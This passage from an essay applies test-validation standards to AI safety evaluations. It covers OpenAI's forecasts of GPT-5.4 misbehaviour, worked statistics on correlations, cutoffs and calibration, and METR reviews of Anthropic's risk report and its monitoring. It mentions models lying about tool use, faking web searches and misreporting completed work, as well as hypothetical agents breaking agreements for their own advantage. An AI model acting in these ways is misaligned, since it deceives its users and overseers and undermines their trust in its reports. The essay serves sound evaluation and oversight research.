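Williams and colleagues did use the real outcome. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from hateful content to lying about its use of tools, and compared the forecasts with logged conversations from the 7th to the 21st day after release. They also made retrospective comparisons for earlier GPT-5 models. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

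The forecasts had two rivals. One was to assume that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests made from real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave, which covers only nine of the 20 kinds. The team registered its forecast before release, revised it afterwards, and later corrected errors in the comparison figures:

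| Version | When the team settled it | Closer than the previous model's rate | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 kinds (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecast | 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected comparison | After seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

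The p-values refer to the average advantage across all the kinds. Each gives the probability of an advantage at least that large if neither method were really better.

Only the first row is a full predictive study, and there the simulation did not clearly beat either rival. The revised forecast deserves nearly as much trust, since the team had not seen the outcomes and so could not have fitted the forecast to them. But it came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. In the corrected comparison, the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is modest, and Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat it as confirmed. The simulation did not, in any version, reliably do better than assuming that nothing would change.

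Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective comparisons. In all 13, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which cases will change that much. Results for all 27 comparable cases are a better guide to what a developer could expect, and there the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

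Logged conversations are a highly relevant criterion, because the claim is about what ChatGPT does for its users, but they are somewhat deficient. The team left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive requests. The grader also labelled only one reply in each conversation, so it could miss misbehaviour that builds up over several replies.

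The length and timing of follow-up matter here, as they do for reconviction. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This may be partly because OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions and other settings after release. The same forecasts could therefore have scored better or worse over a different window, such as days 30 to 44. The team fixed its window in advance, so it couldn't choose one that favoured its forecasts.

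A harder problem is that the same graders labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If a grader misses half of the cases in which a model lies about its tools, the forecast and the outcome will both be half the true rate, and they will still match. Under Standard 1.16, researchers should point out this kind of shared error. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from fixed procedures that may be imperfect, and that spotting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning being honest. As an independent check, people could label a random sample of the real replies without knowing the forecast.

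Forecast and actual rates can differ even when the same grader measures both. The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Outsiders can't repeat this study because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll also tried a public substitute. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The two sets of rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one.

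For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model works as an agent, such as misreporting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when few people used chatbots as agents. The study's design is closer to concurrent than predictive, because Sheahan and Carroll report no forecast fixed before they saw the real rates. The age of the conversations doesn't make it predictive, since the test consists of the models' new replies.

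Both studies come from one company and concern its own models, so they can't show whether a test would correctly rank competing products by their behaviour in use. They demonstrate that a developer can check its forecasts against deployment and publish the errors. OpenAI notes that many of its conventional evaluations already draw on real traffic, which should make it easier to predict behaviour in deployment from them than from invented scenarios.

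### Outcomes too rare or too harmful to wait for

Developers can reasonably object that the outcomes people fear most are too rare ever to serve as a usable criterion. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, and the developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance. The team's search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 had a similar limit. With about 700,000 real replies, it could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming it finds everything that appears at least ten times.

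The other half of the objection is that collecting outcomes can cause harm. Nobody should give an agent access to a hospital's computers to find out whether a test of its restraint was right. Williams and colleagues make this point about unreleased models, which could leak data or damage live systems during the evaluation meant to forecast such harm. A developer that takes its tests seriously will also hold back or retrain a model that does badly, so the models that score worst never produce deployment records. Employers have the same gap, because rejected applicants never receive a supervisor's rating.

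The objection is much weaker for ordinary failures. GPT-5.4 misrepresented what work it had completed in about 1 in 390 of its real replies and invented facts in about 1 in 310. A company with millions of users can measure these rates within days, so their rarity doesn't justify leaving them out of a report.

AERA, APA and NCME treat no type of evidence as inherently better than another, and accept that people may have to rely on less data where collecting it is costly. When a criterion study isn't feasible, SIOP lets employers use other evidence, such as a close match between the test's content and the work, or results from similar jobs. For severe outcomes, an AI developer could likewise have security experts map out how an agent might do serious damage, build scenarios for each step, and show that the scenarios cover the important routes to that damage.

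Evidence of this kind can support a narrower claim, that the agent did no damage in 400 scenarios that experts consider realistic. Nobody has compared the scenarios with any record of use, so the evidence can't support a claim about how often the agent will do damage in use. The strongest evidence is hardest to get for the outcomes with the highest stakes, which are the ones that most need it.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating some rare outcomes by testing risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a request to delete customer records, and that the agent deletes the wrong records in 2 out of 1,000 such conversations. If it never does so in other conversations, the overall rate is 1 in 5 million. The developer found two failures by testing 1,000 deletion requests, but would have needed about 10 million ordinary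 conversations to expect that many. The estimate depends on how well the developer guesses which conversations are risky, and new tools may create risks that no old conversation contains.

A developer can also use a milder outcome as the criterion. The help desk can't wait for an agent to destroy its customer database, but it can log every time the agent changes a record it had no reason to change. If a test predicts these small oversteps, that is criterion evidence, but only about small oversteps. To extend it to disasters, the developer would have to argue that both have the same cause. That argument could fail, because an agent might be careless with minor permissions and very careful with major ones, or the reverse.

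## Reporting how accurate the predictions are

Suppose the company hires every help desk applicant who scores above 136 on the questionnaire and considers nothing else. Six months later it has questionnaire scores and supervisors' ratings for 100 new employees, and the two correlate at 0.30. A correlation of 0 would mean no straight-line relationship between scores and ratings, and 1 would mean a perfect one. Standards 1.18 to 1.23 cover what the company should report about this correlation before anyone relies on it.

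### How much 100 cases can show

Another 100 employees would have produced a somewhat different correlation. Under Standard 1.20, researchers who draw conclusions beyond their own sample should say how uncertain the figure is. AERA, APA and NCME prefer a standard error or a confidence interval to a significance test alone. For a correlation, the usual method first converts *r* to a scale on which the error is about the same size for every value:

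z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = 0.310

SE = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√97 = 0.102

On that scale the 95% interval is 0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.102. Converted back into correlations, it runs from 0.11 to 0.47.

*Air Force Personnel Center Best Practices Guide* (Kubisiak and Morris, 2020), which advises US Air Force researchers on presenting validation results, reproduces a rule of thumb from the US Department of Labor. Under this rule, a correlation above 0.35 is "very beneficial", one from 0.21 to 0.35 is "likely to be useful", and the usefulness of one from 0.11 to 0.20 depends on circumstances. The help desk's interval is wide enough to include values from all three bands. If a company reported only the 0.30, readers wouldn't know that the test could be anywhere from marginal to very good.

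Small studies can also miss real relationships. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result when a relationship of a given size exists. With 100 employees and a true correlation of 0.30, the power is about 86%. If the true correlation is 0.20, the power falls to about 51%, and the company would need about 194 employees to reach 80%. SIOP's *Principles* warn that an employer may struggle to find enough people for adequate power. They also say researchers should be at least as concerned about missing a real relationship as about finding one that doesn't exist.

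A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that a test is useless. Kubisiak and Morris call such a result "a statement of uncertainty" and say that reports should include the sample size for each analysis and a power analysis. In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to explain how they arrived at the study size and why it was sufficient. They also ask for the number of outcome events in each analysis, since a study of 10,000 patients may include only 12 heart attacks.

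### What a particular score predicts

Under Standard 1.18, anyone who claims that a certain score predicts adequate or inadequate performance should report the levels of performance that go with given scores. AERA, APA and NCME consider a regression equation more useful for this than a correlation. A correlation is of little use to a manager deciding about an applicant who scored 140.

Suppose the 100 employees' scores average 150 with a standard deviation of 10, and their ratings average 4.5 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.30 × 1/10, or 0.03 rating points for each point on the questionnaire:

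predicted rating = 4.5 + 0.03 × (score − 150)

Individual ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.30²), or 0.95. If the company counts a rating of 4 as adequate, and if the scatter follows a bell curve, it can print this:

| Questionnaire score | Predicted rating | Chance of a rating of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 4.2 | 58% |
| 150 | 4.5 | 70% |
| 160 | 4.8 | 80% |
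| 170 | 5.1 | 88% |

The table clearly shows that the questionnaire helps but will still often be wrong about individuals, since more than half the people who score 140 turn out fine.

The company hired only people who scored above 136, so range restriction lowers the correlation in its sample. Hiring people directly on their scores does not bias the equation's slope in the same way, as Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*. The company could use the same line for applicants, but for anyone below 136 it would be assuming that the line stays straight where it has no data.

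AERA, APA and NCME also warn against judging the relationship between test scores and outcomes from extreme groups. If the company tested only its ten best and ten worst employees, it would probably find a large gap in scores and learn little about the many people in between. An AI developer does much the same when it shows that a test separates an ordinary model from one that researchers trained to misbehave.

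Standard 1.19 covers tests that people use alongside other information. Suppose the help desk already interviews applicants, that interview scores correlate at 0.40 with the later ratings, and that interview and questionnaire correlate with each other at 0.50. For two predictors, the correlation between the ratings and the best weighted combination is:

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)] = √[(0.09 + 0.16 − 0.12)/0.75] = 0.42

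Adding the questionnaire to the interview would raise the correlation from 0.40 to 0.42. With 100 cases, an improvement that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The questionnaire's own correlation of 0.30 was accurate, but the interview already predicts much of what the questionnaire does.

The 0.42 is also slightly too high, because the formula uses the weights that best fit these 100 people. Some of that fit is due to chance and won't carry over to the next 100. AERA, APA and NCME therefore want researchers to cross-validate such results, for example by working out the weights on one part of the sample and testing them on the rest.

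The obvious baseline for an AI evaluation is a prediction based on what a buyer already knows, such as the model's general capability or how the previous version behaved. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were not reliably more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The forecasts would have looked better in a report that omitted this comparison.

### Correcting the correlation

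The help desk wants to know how well the questionnaire works for applicants. The 0.30 probably understates this, because the company has data only on people above the cutoff and because supervisors' ratings contain error.

Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15, which is 1.5 times the 10 in the sample. When an employer has selected directly on the test, the correction for range restriction is:

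r′ = rU/√[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

where U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the sample's. With *r* = 0.30 and U = 1.5, this is 0.45/√1.1125, or 0.43.

The correction for an unreliable criterion divides the correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60 among people as varied as the applicants, the corrected correlation is 0.43/√0.60, or about 0.55. This estimates how strongly questionnaire scores would correlate with perfectly measured teamwork if the company hired everyone who applied.

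But the company has ratings only for the people it hired, so the 0.60 will usually come from them too. In that case, the 0.60 describes the restricted sample, and the company reverses the order of the corrections. It first divides 0.30 by √0.60, which gives 0.39, and then applies the range restriction formula, which gives 0.53.

| Correlation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
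| Corrected for range restriction only | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| Then for reliability, if the 0.60 describes applicants | 0.55 | 0.21 to 0.80 |
| Corrected for reliability first, if the 0.60 describes the sample | 0.53 | 0.21 to 0.75 |

To get the intervals, the company can apply each correction to both ends of the original interval, following Kubisiak and Morris. The corrected estimates are higher but less precise. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 1.5 and the 0.60, which the company has only estimated.

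The difference between 0.53 and 0.55 hardly matters, but adjusting the correlation from 0.30 to 0.53 moves the questionnaire from "likely to be useful" to "very beneficial" without any new observations. Under Standard 1.21, researchers who adjust a correlation should therefore report both the adjusted and unadjusted values, the procedure, and every statistic used in the adjustment.

Neither correction removes error in the questionnaire itself. Kubisiak and Morris advise against correcting for that error in hiring studies, because the company will have to use the questionnaire as it is. Researchers studying the construct sometimes make this correction, and Standard 1.21 then requires them to label the result clearly as adjusted.

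Kubisiak and Morris want technical reports to give both the corrected and uncorrected values, but they accept the corrected value alone in a short briefing if the briefing makes clear what kind of correction was made. That seems too lenient, because the people who decide whether to adopt a test mostly read the briefing, and a second number takes up almost no room.

### The dispute over range restriction

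The unadjusted value matters because corrections can be too large. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that psychologists in their field, themselves included, had been overcorrecting validity estimates for decades. They had used and taught the same methods.

The problem arose in meta-analyses because correcting for range restriction requires the spread of scores among applicants, which most studies don't report. Meta-analysts therefore took the average U from the studies that did report it and applied it to all of them. This is sound if those studies are typical, but Sackett and colleagues argue that they aren't, because almost all of them are predictive, while most hiring studies are concurrent and have no applicants' scores to report.

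Concurrent studies should also need much less correction. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of the scores falls to about 60% of its original value, so U is 1.67. But employees in a concurrent study were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview. Hiring on an interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores are correlated. Sackett and colleagues could find no correlations between different kinds of selection method higher than around 0.50. At a correlation of 0.50, the standard deviation stays at 90% or more of its original value unless the employer hired fewer than about one applicant in ten.

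By this argument, U would probably be no more than about 1.11 if the 100 help desk employees had been hired through interviews and had taken the questionnaire afterwards. The two corrections would then raise the observed 0.30 to about 0.42 rather than 0.53.

Sackett and colleagues used corrections they considered more appropriate, often making none for range restriction, and this lowered the average estimates for most established selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20. The estimate for tests of general cognitive ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, ranked first.

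Several psychologists disagreed with the advice against correcting concurrent studies. Oh and colleagues called it sweeping. They noted that on tests of cognitive ability, the spread of scores among employees averages 70-something percent of the spread among applicants, compared with 90-something percent for personality measures. They also cited older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar raw correlations, which they took as a sign that range restriction affects both about equally.

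Neither point is conclusive. The figure for cognitive tests presumably comes largely from studies where the spread of applicants' scores was known, and the dispute is about whether those studies are typical. Similar raw correlations could also have other causes, since applicants and employees differ in how hard they try and how much they exaggerate.

Oh and colleagues argue more convincingly that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean the range was unrestricted. Leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that U is exactly 1. They prefer to estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national norms for job applicants, reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job resemble each other more. An earlier study by Sackett found a reduction of about 10%. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving out the correction only where no credible values of U were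 available, so the two sides disagree mainly about which values are credible.

Others take stronger positions on each side. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends range restriction corrections in concurrent studies and rejects the lower figure for cognitive ability. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but calls any use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice".

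An employer can report its results without waiting for them to agree. If the help desk's report gives the observed correlation of 0.30, the U of 1.5 and the reliability of 0.60, readers who distrust the range restriction correction can leave it out and get 0.39 instead of 0.53, and readers with a better estimate of U can use that. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, the best-known earlier one in the field, printed only corrected values, so readers who later doubted the corrections couldn't undo them from the summary.

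Standards 1.22 and 1.23 apply the same reasoning to people who cite a meta-analysis instead of doing their own study. Under Standard 1.22, they should make sure the test and criterion in the new setting are comparable with those in the pooled studies, and note any important differences. Under Standard 1.23, the report should explain how the meta-analysts found and coded the studies, what they assumed when they corrected for artefacts such as range restriction, and how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions.

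Validity can also vary widely around the average. In the revised estimates, structured interviews have a mean validity of 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. A company that expects 0.42 from its own interviews based on the literature may get less than half of that.

### Four hundred agents and a cutoff

Many outcomes either happen or don't, and a user often has to turn a score into a yes or a no. Suppose that researchers run 400 different AI agents through the pool game, the test of restraint over a shared resource, before companies deploy them. The researchers flag every agent that scores below 80. Over the next three months, 40 of the 400 defect, meaning that they break an agreement with another agent or a colleague to their own advantage. The test had flagged 100 agents, and 28 of those were among the 40:

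| | Defected | Did not defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 12 | 288 | 300 |
| **Total** | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Four common statistics come from this table:

| Statistic | What it tells the reader | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of defectors that the test flagged | 28/40 | 70% |
| Specificity | Share of the others that it left alone | 288/360 | 80% |
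| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged agents that defected | 28/100 | 28% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged agents that did not | 288/300 | 96% |

A developer could advertise the 96% and a critic could object that 72% of the flags were wrong, and both would be telling the truth. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because 90% of all the agents didn't defect. Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The test classified 316 of the 400 agents correctly, or 79%, while a test that never flagged anything would have classified 90% correctly.

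The two predictive values depend on how common defection is. Suppose the test keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but a company uses it on 10,000 agents, only 1% of which will defect. The test would catch 70 of the 100 defectors and wrongly flag 1,980 of the other 9,900 agents, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. If a report gives a predictive value without the base rate, the share of cases that have the outcome, readers can learn very little from it about how the test will perform where they work.

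The sensitivity and specificity estimates are also uncertain. Sensitivity is based on only 40 defectors, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. Specificity is based on 360 cases, so its interval is narrower, from 76% to 84%.

Collins and colleagues ask researchers to justify any classification and explain how they chose the threshold. If the researchers tried every cutoff from 50 to 95 on these 400 agents and kept the best one, the 70% and 80% would be too high, for the same reason as the 0.42 in the hiring example. If they fixed the cutoff beforehand or set it on other agents, the figures would not be inflated in this way.

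Whether 80 is a good cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a needless flag does 1 unit of harm, by taking up a reviewer's time, and a missed defector does *c* units. The total harm is then 72 + 12*c* if the company uses the test, 40*c* if it flags nobody, and 360 if it flags all 400 agents, because 360 of them are harmless. The test does better than flagging nobody when *c* is above about 2.6, and better than flagging everyone when *c* is below 24. If a missed defector does a hundred times the harm of a needless review, the company should skip the test and review every agent.

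In medicine, this kind of comparison is called clinical utility. Collins and colleagues list it with discrimination and calibration among the performance measures researchers might use, and ask them to specify which ones they chose and why.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well scores separate cases with the outcome from cases without it. Researchers usually report it as the c statistic, also known as AUC or AUROC. In this example, it is the chance that a randomly chosen defector had a worse score than a randomly chosen agent who did not defect. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using only whether the test flagged each agent gives a c statistic of 0.75, counting ties as half.

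Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose the researchers use the flag to predict that a flagged agent has a 50% chance of defecting and an unflagged agent has a 4% chance. The 4% figure is right, but the 50% figure is far too high, since 28% of flagged agents defected. Together, the predictions imply 62 defections, when there were 40.

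This mistake doesn't affect the c statistic, which depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the 50% to 28%, or to 90%, leaves it at 0.75. But a company that had decided to shut down any agent with at least a 40% chance of defecting would shut down all 100 flagged agents because of the error. Collins and colleagues recommend showing calibration as a graph of predicted against observed values. If researchers correct a model after finding such an error, their report should describe the correction and give the updated model's results.

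RAGEE's panellists were split over whether to require researchers to report calibration. Both positions have merit, but a requirement would be hard to apply to the many violence risk assessments that sort people into low, moderate and high risk without attaching a probability, because there is nothing to calibrate. Rates of violence also differ so much between places and follow-up periods that a probability that is right for one prison may be wrong for another.

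A parole board that hears "high risk" will probably imagine some percentage, even if the assessment doesn't give one. Researchers can at least report the share of each risk group that went on to have the outcome. If a study reports only discrimination, the board may learn that high-risk prisoners are more likely to be violent than low-risk ones without learning that most of the high-risk group did nothing violent.

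Good overall figures can also hide a group for which the test fails. Suppose that 10 of the 40 defectors were agents that handle payments, and that the test caught 3 of these and 25 of the other 30. Sensitivity is then 70% overall, but 30% for payment agents and 83% for the rest. The 30% is based on only 10 cases, so its interval runs from about 11% to 60%, but a bank using payment agents would still want to know about it. The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes performance for key subgroups, with confidence intervals. In medicine, the main concern is performance across patients who differ in age, sex or ethnicity. Collins and colleagues warn that unrepresentative evaluation data can bias these subgroup estimates.

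Finally, TRIPOD+AI calls for enough detail about the full prediction model for other people to make predictions for new individuals and test the model independently. The regression equation and the scoring key would be enough for the help desk's questionnaire. For the pool game, a developer would have to release the game's program, the scoring rule and the cutoff.

Collins and colleagues allow researchers to provide an application programming interface, through which outsiders can submit cases without seeing the workings, as long as the researchers state any restrictions on access. This option could suit a developer that objects to publishing a test because other companies could train their models on it.

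### What a mean score leaves out

AI evaluation reports mostly give mean scores or rates of misbehaviour, sometimes with an error bar, and rank models by them. Those numbers aren't enough to calculate any of the statistics in this section. An average score of 88 for the 400 agents in the pool game, for example, would be the same even if the 40 that later defected had been the 40 highest scorers.

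A ranking has the same limitation. Given a record of which agents defected, readers can check whether those agents ranked near the bottom, which is discrimination. They can't tell from the ranking whether the last-place agent has a 90% or a 2% chance of defecting. A developer who calls a model "safe to deploy" because it scored above 90 is making the kind of claim that Standard 1.18 covers, and should report how often models scoring above 90 went wrong.

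AI research does report sensitivity and the c statistic, most often in work on monitors, which are programs that check an agent's actions for misconduct. These studies usually test whether a monitor detects misconduct in a transcript it is given. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a test score from before release predicts later behaviour. OpenAI's comparisons of forecast and actual rates in ChatGPT come closer because they check calibration, though for kinds of misbehaviour and not for individual models.

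Most developers have too few models to fill a table like the one for the 400 agents, but they could build one by counting situations instead of models. For example, a developer could use a test to predict which of 400 types of customer request are likely to lead a single agent to overstep its permissions, then check the predictions against the logs. The figures would apply only to that agent, but that may be all a company about to deploy it needs.

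Studies that do compare many models have the opposite problem to range restriction. Researchers tend to include models ranging from the small and old to the newest and largest, which often produces high correlations. Suppose a safety test correlates at 0.80 with behaviour in deployment across such a group, and a buyer is choosing among leading models whose scores vary half as much. The same formula, with U = 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.55 among the leading models. Here too, the buyer can calculate this only if the report gives the raw correlation and the spread of the scores.

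## Reporting all results, conflicts of interest and access to data

Researchers can calculate a correlation properly, report its interval and label every correction, and still mislead readers by leaving out their other results. Suppose a second call centre gives the cooperativeness questionnaire to 100 staff and compares the scores with ten outcomes, including supervisors' ratings, attendance, customer satisfaction and the completeness of handover notes. Nine of the correlations fall between −0.12 and 0.09. The tenth, with handover notes, is 0.22 (p = 0.03). The company reports that the questionnaire predicts good handovers and omits the other nine outcomes.

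Even if the questionnaire predicted nothing, the chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outcomes at a call centre are probably related to one another, which lowers that figure somewhat. The company's statement about handovers is accurate, and few readers would question it because the link sounds sensible, but the company could have explained a link with attendance almost as easily.

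Someone who saw all ten correlations, which average about 0.01, would probably treat the 0.22 as something to check. The company could test another 100 employees on handover notes alone. If there is no real relationship, a second significant correlation in the same direction would occur only about one time in 40.

An AI developer can mislead readers in the same way with a list of benchmarks. A new model that is no better than the old one will beat it on about half of a set of noisy tests. If the developer runs ten tests and reports only the five wins, readers see improvement on every test listed. This can happen unintentionally, because the people writing the report may find the tests that showed a change more interesting.

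### What the four documents ask for

SIOP's *Principles* describe a technical validation report, which should contain enough detail for another professional to evaluate the study and repeat it. The report should include all results, even those that are unfavourable or not significant. The call centre would therefore have to report all ten correlations and describe the jobs, the staff, the questionnaire and how it measured each outcome.

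A technical report covers one study, but people may use a test for decades. Chapter 7 of the AERA, APA and NCME *Standards* covers the manuals and other documents that accompany a test. Developers should document the test's rationale, its recommended uses, and the evidence for those uses. If people use the scores to predict behaviour, developers should give them the evidence for those predictions (Standard 7.12). Developers should also make the documents available to the appropriate people in good time (Standard 7.13) and update them after any substantial change to the test (Standard 7.14).

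In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues group six disclosures under item 18:

| Item | What researchers report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 18a | Who funded the study, and the funders' role | Judge whether a funder could have influenced the result |
| 18b | Conflicts of interest | Look for confirmation from people with nothing to gain |
| 18c | Where to find the protocol, if there is one | Compare the planned analysis with the published one |
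| 18d | Registration details, if any | Check that the study existed before its results did |
| 18e | Whether the data are available | Repeat the analysis, or try a different one |
| 18f | Whether the analysis code is available | Find errors that the text doesn't reveal |

If the call centre had registered supervisors' ratings as its main outcome, readers could have seen that it later switched to handover notes. Registration reveals such a change only if someone compares the registered plan with the published report. Collins and colleagues cite reviews finding that studies of medical prediction models rarely follow open science practices and are prone to "spin", meaning that researchers overinterpret their results.

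RAGEE has four disclosure items, and conflicts of interest in its field can be direct. A psychologist may write a violence risk assessment, sell it to prisons, and then publish a study of how well it works. The study may be sound, but a parole board would want to know that the psychologist earns royalties from the assessment, and would have good reason to look for a study by someone else.

A developer that publishes a system card has an obvious conflict of interest, because it is reporting on its own product. Readers are less likely to know whether it paid an outside tester, or whether it could edit or block the tester's report, so these are the facts the developer most needs to disclose.

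### What researchers may keep confidential

SIOP lets reports withhold test content and scoring algorithms, because applicants could learn the best answers if the questionnaire's publisher printed all 40 statements with the scoring key. SIOP still expects detailed documentation of the scoring. The publisher could explain how many statements cover each part of cooperativeness, which ones are scored in reverse, how it treats blank answers, and how it combines the ratings into a total. It could also print two or three sample statements.

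AI developers give three main reasons for withholding information. Test items may end up in training data, details of dangerous capabilities may help criminals, and commercial information may help competitors. All three can be good reasons, but each covers less than a developer might like:

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting test items | Exact questions and answers | The number and kinds of items, samples, the scoring method, any result |
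| Preventing misuse | Working attack steps, recipes, prompts that defeat safeguards | Whether the model succeeded, how many attempts it had, how hard the testers tried |
| Protecting commercial information | Training methods, ways of speeding up research | Poor scores, the number of tests run, the error in a score, conflicts of interest |

SIOP expects the questionnaire's publisher to report complete results, even if a low correlation could hurt sales. An AI developer could argue that a poor score is commercially sensitive because customers might leave, but if damage to sales were a sufficient reason to withhold results, companies could leave out every unfavourable finding.

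An attacker could use a precise success rate on a biological weapons test to choose between companies' models. A developer might therefore reasonably give outside experts the exact rate and tell the public only whether it exceeded a threshold fixed in advance, though readers would then have to trust those experts.

### Omitted results, changed tests and registered plans

Readers of a system card usually can't tell how many tests the developer ran. They can see where text has been redacted, but not whether a test was left out from the start. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raises this concern about a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. He credits the company with volunteering unfavourable findings, including that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, provided that it hasn't silently left out something worse.

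Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a longer companion to the company's system cards. It runs to 186 pages, and the company publishes a new edition every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report follows Standard 7.14 closely by listing, near the front, what has changed since the last edition, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers need this list to compare verdicts between editions, because a verdict can change when the threshold moves, even if the models stay the same.

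Changing the test causes the same problem. Suppose the cooperative agent's developer rewrites the pool game between releases. The old agent scored 84 on the old game and the new agent scores 91 on the new one, so cooperation seems to have risen by seven points. If the old agent scores 90 on the new game, six of those seven points came from the easier game. A developer that changes a test can usually run the previous model on the new version, as long as it still has that model.

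Registering the test plan would make omissions visible. Before testing a new model, the developer would file a dated list of its tests, their versions, the number of runs and any thresholds, then account for every entry in the system card. OpenAI did something similar when Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecast before release and later published every version, including the correction that made their method look worse.

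Safety testers need to follow up surprises, which no plan can list in advance. They can still do so if the card marks those tests as unplanned, just as medical researchers label exploratory analyses.

### What outside readers found in the private evidence

A developer that can't publish its evidence can show it to an outsider who reports on it. Anthropic has done this several times with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's reviews make it possible to compare what the public could read with what the evidence showed.

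Three of its researchers examined the August report's chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The researchers state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

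Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

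A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the right verdict partly for the wrong reasons. This matters once there is a more capable model, because a low rating that depends on good monitoring might still hold for that model, but one that depends on limited capability would need a new argument.

Detailed examples of monitoring failures could help someone evade the monitors, so Anthropic may have been right to withhold the examples. It could still have told the public that they made its monitoring look weaker.

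The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company uses a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold. In the public report, it wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

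METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told the public that it was less confident in this assessment. Even so, readers would judge the urgency differently if told "plausibly already" rather than "not yet". Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for the difference, because knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold would not help a competitor build a better one.

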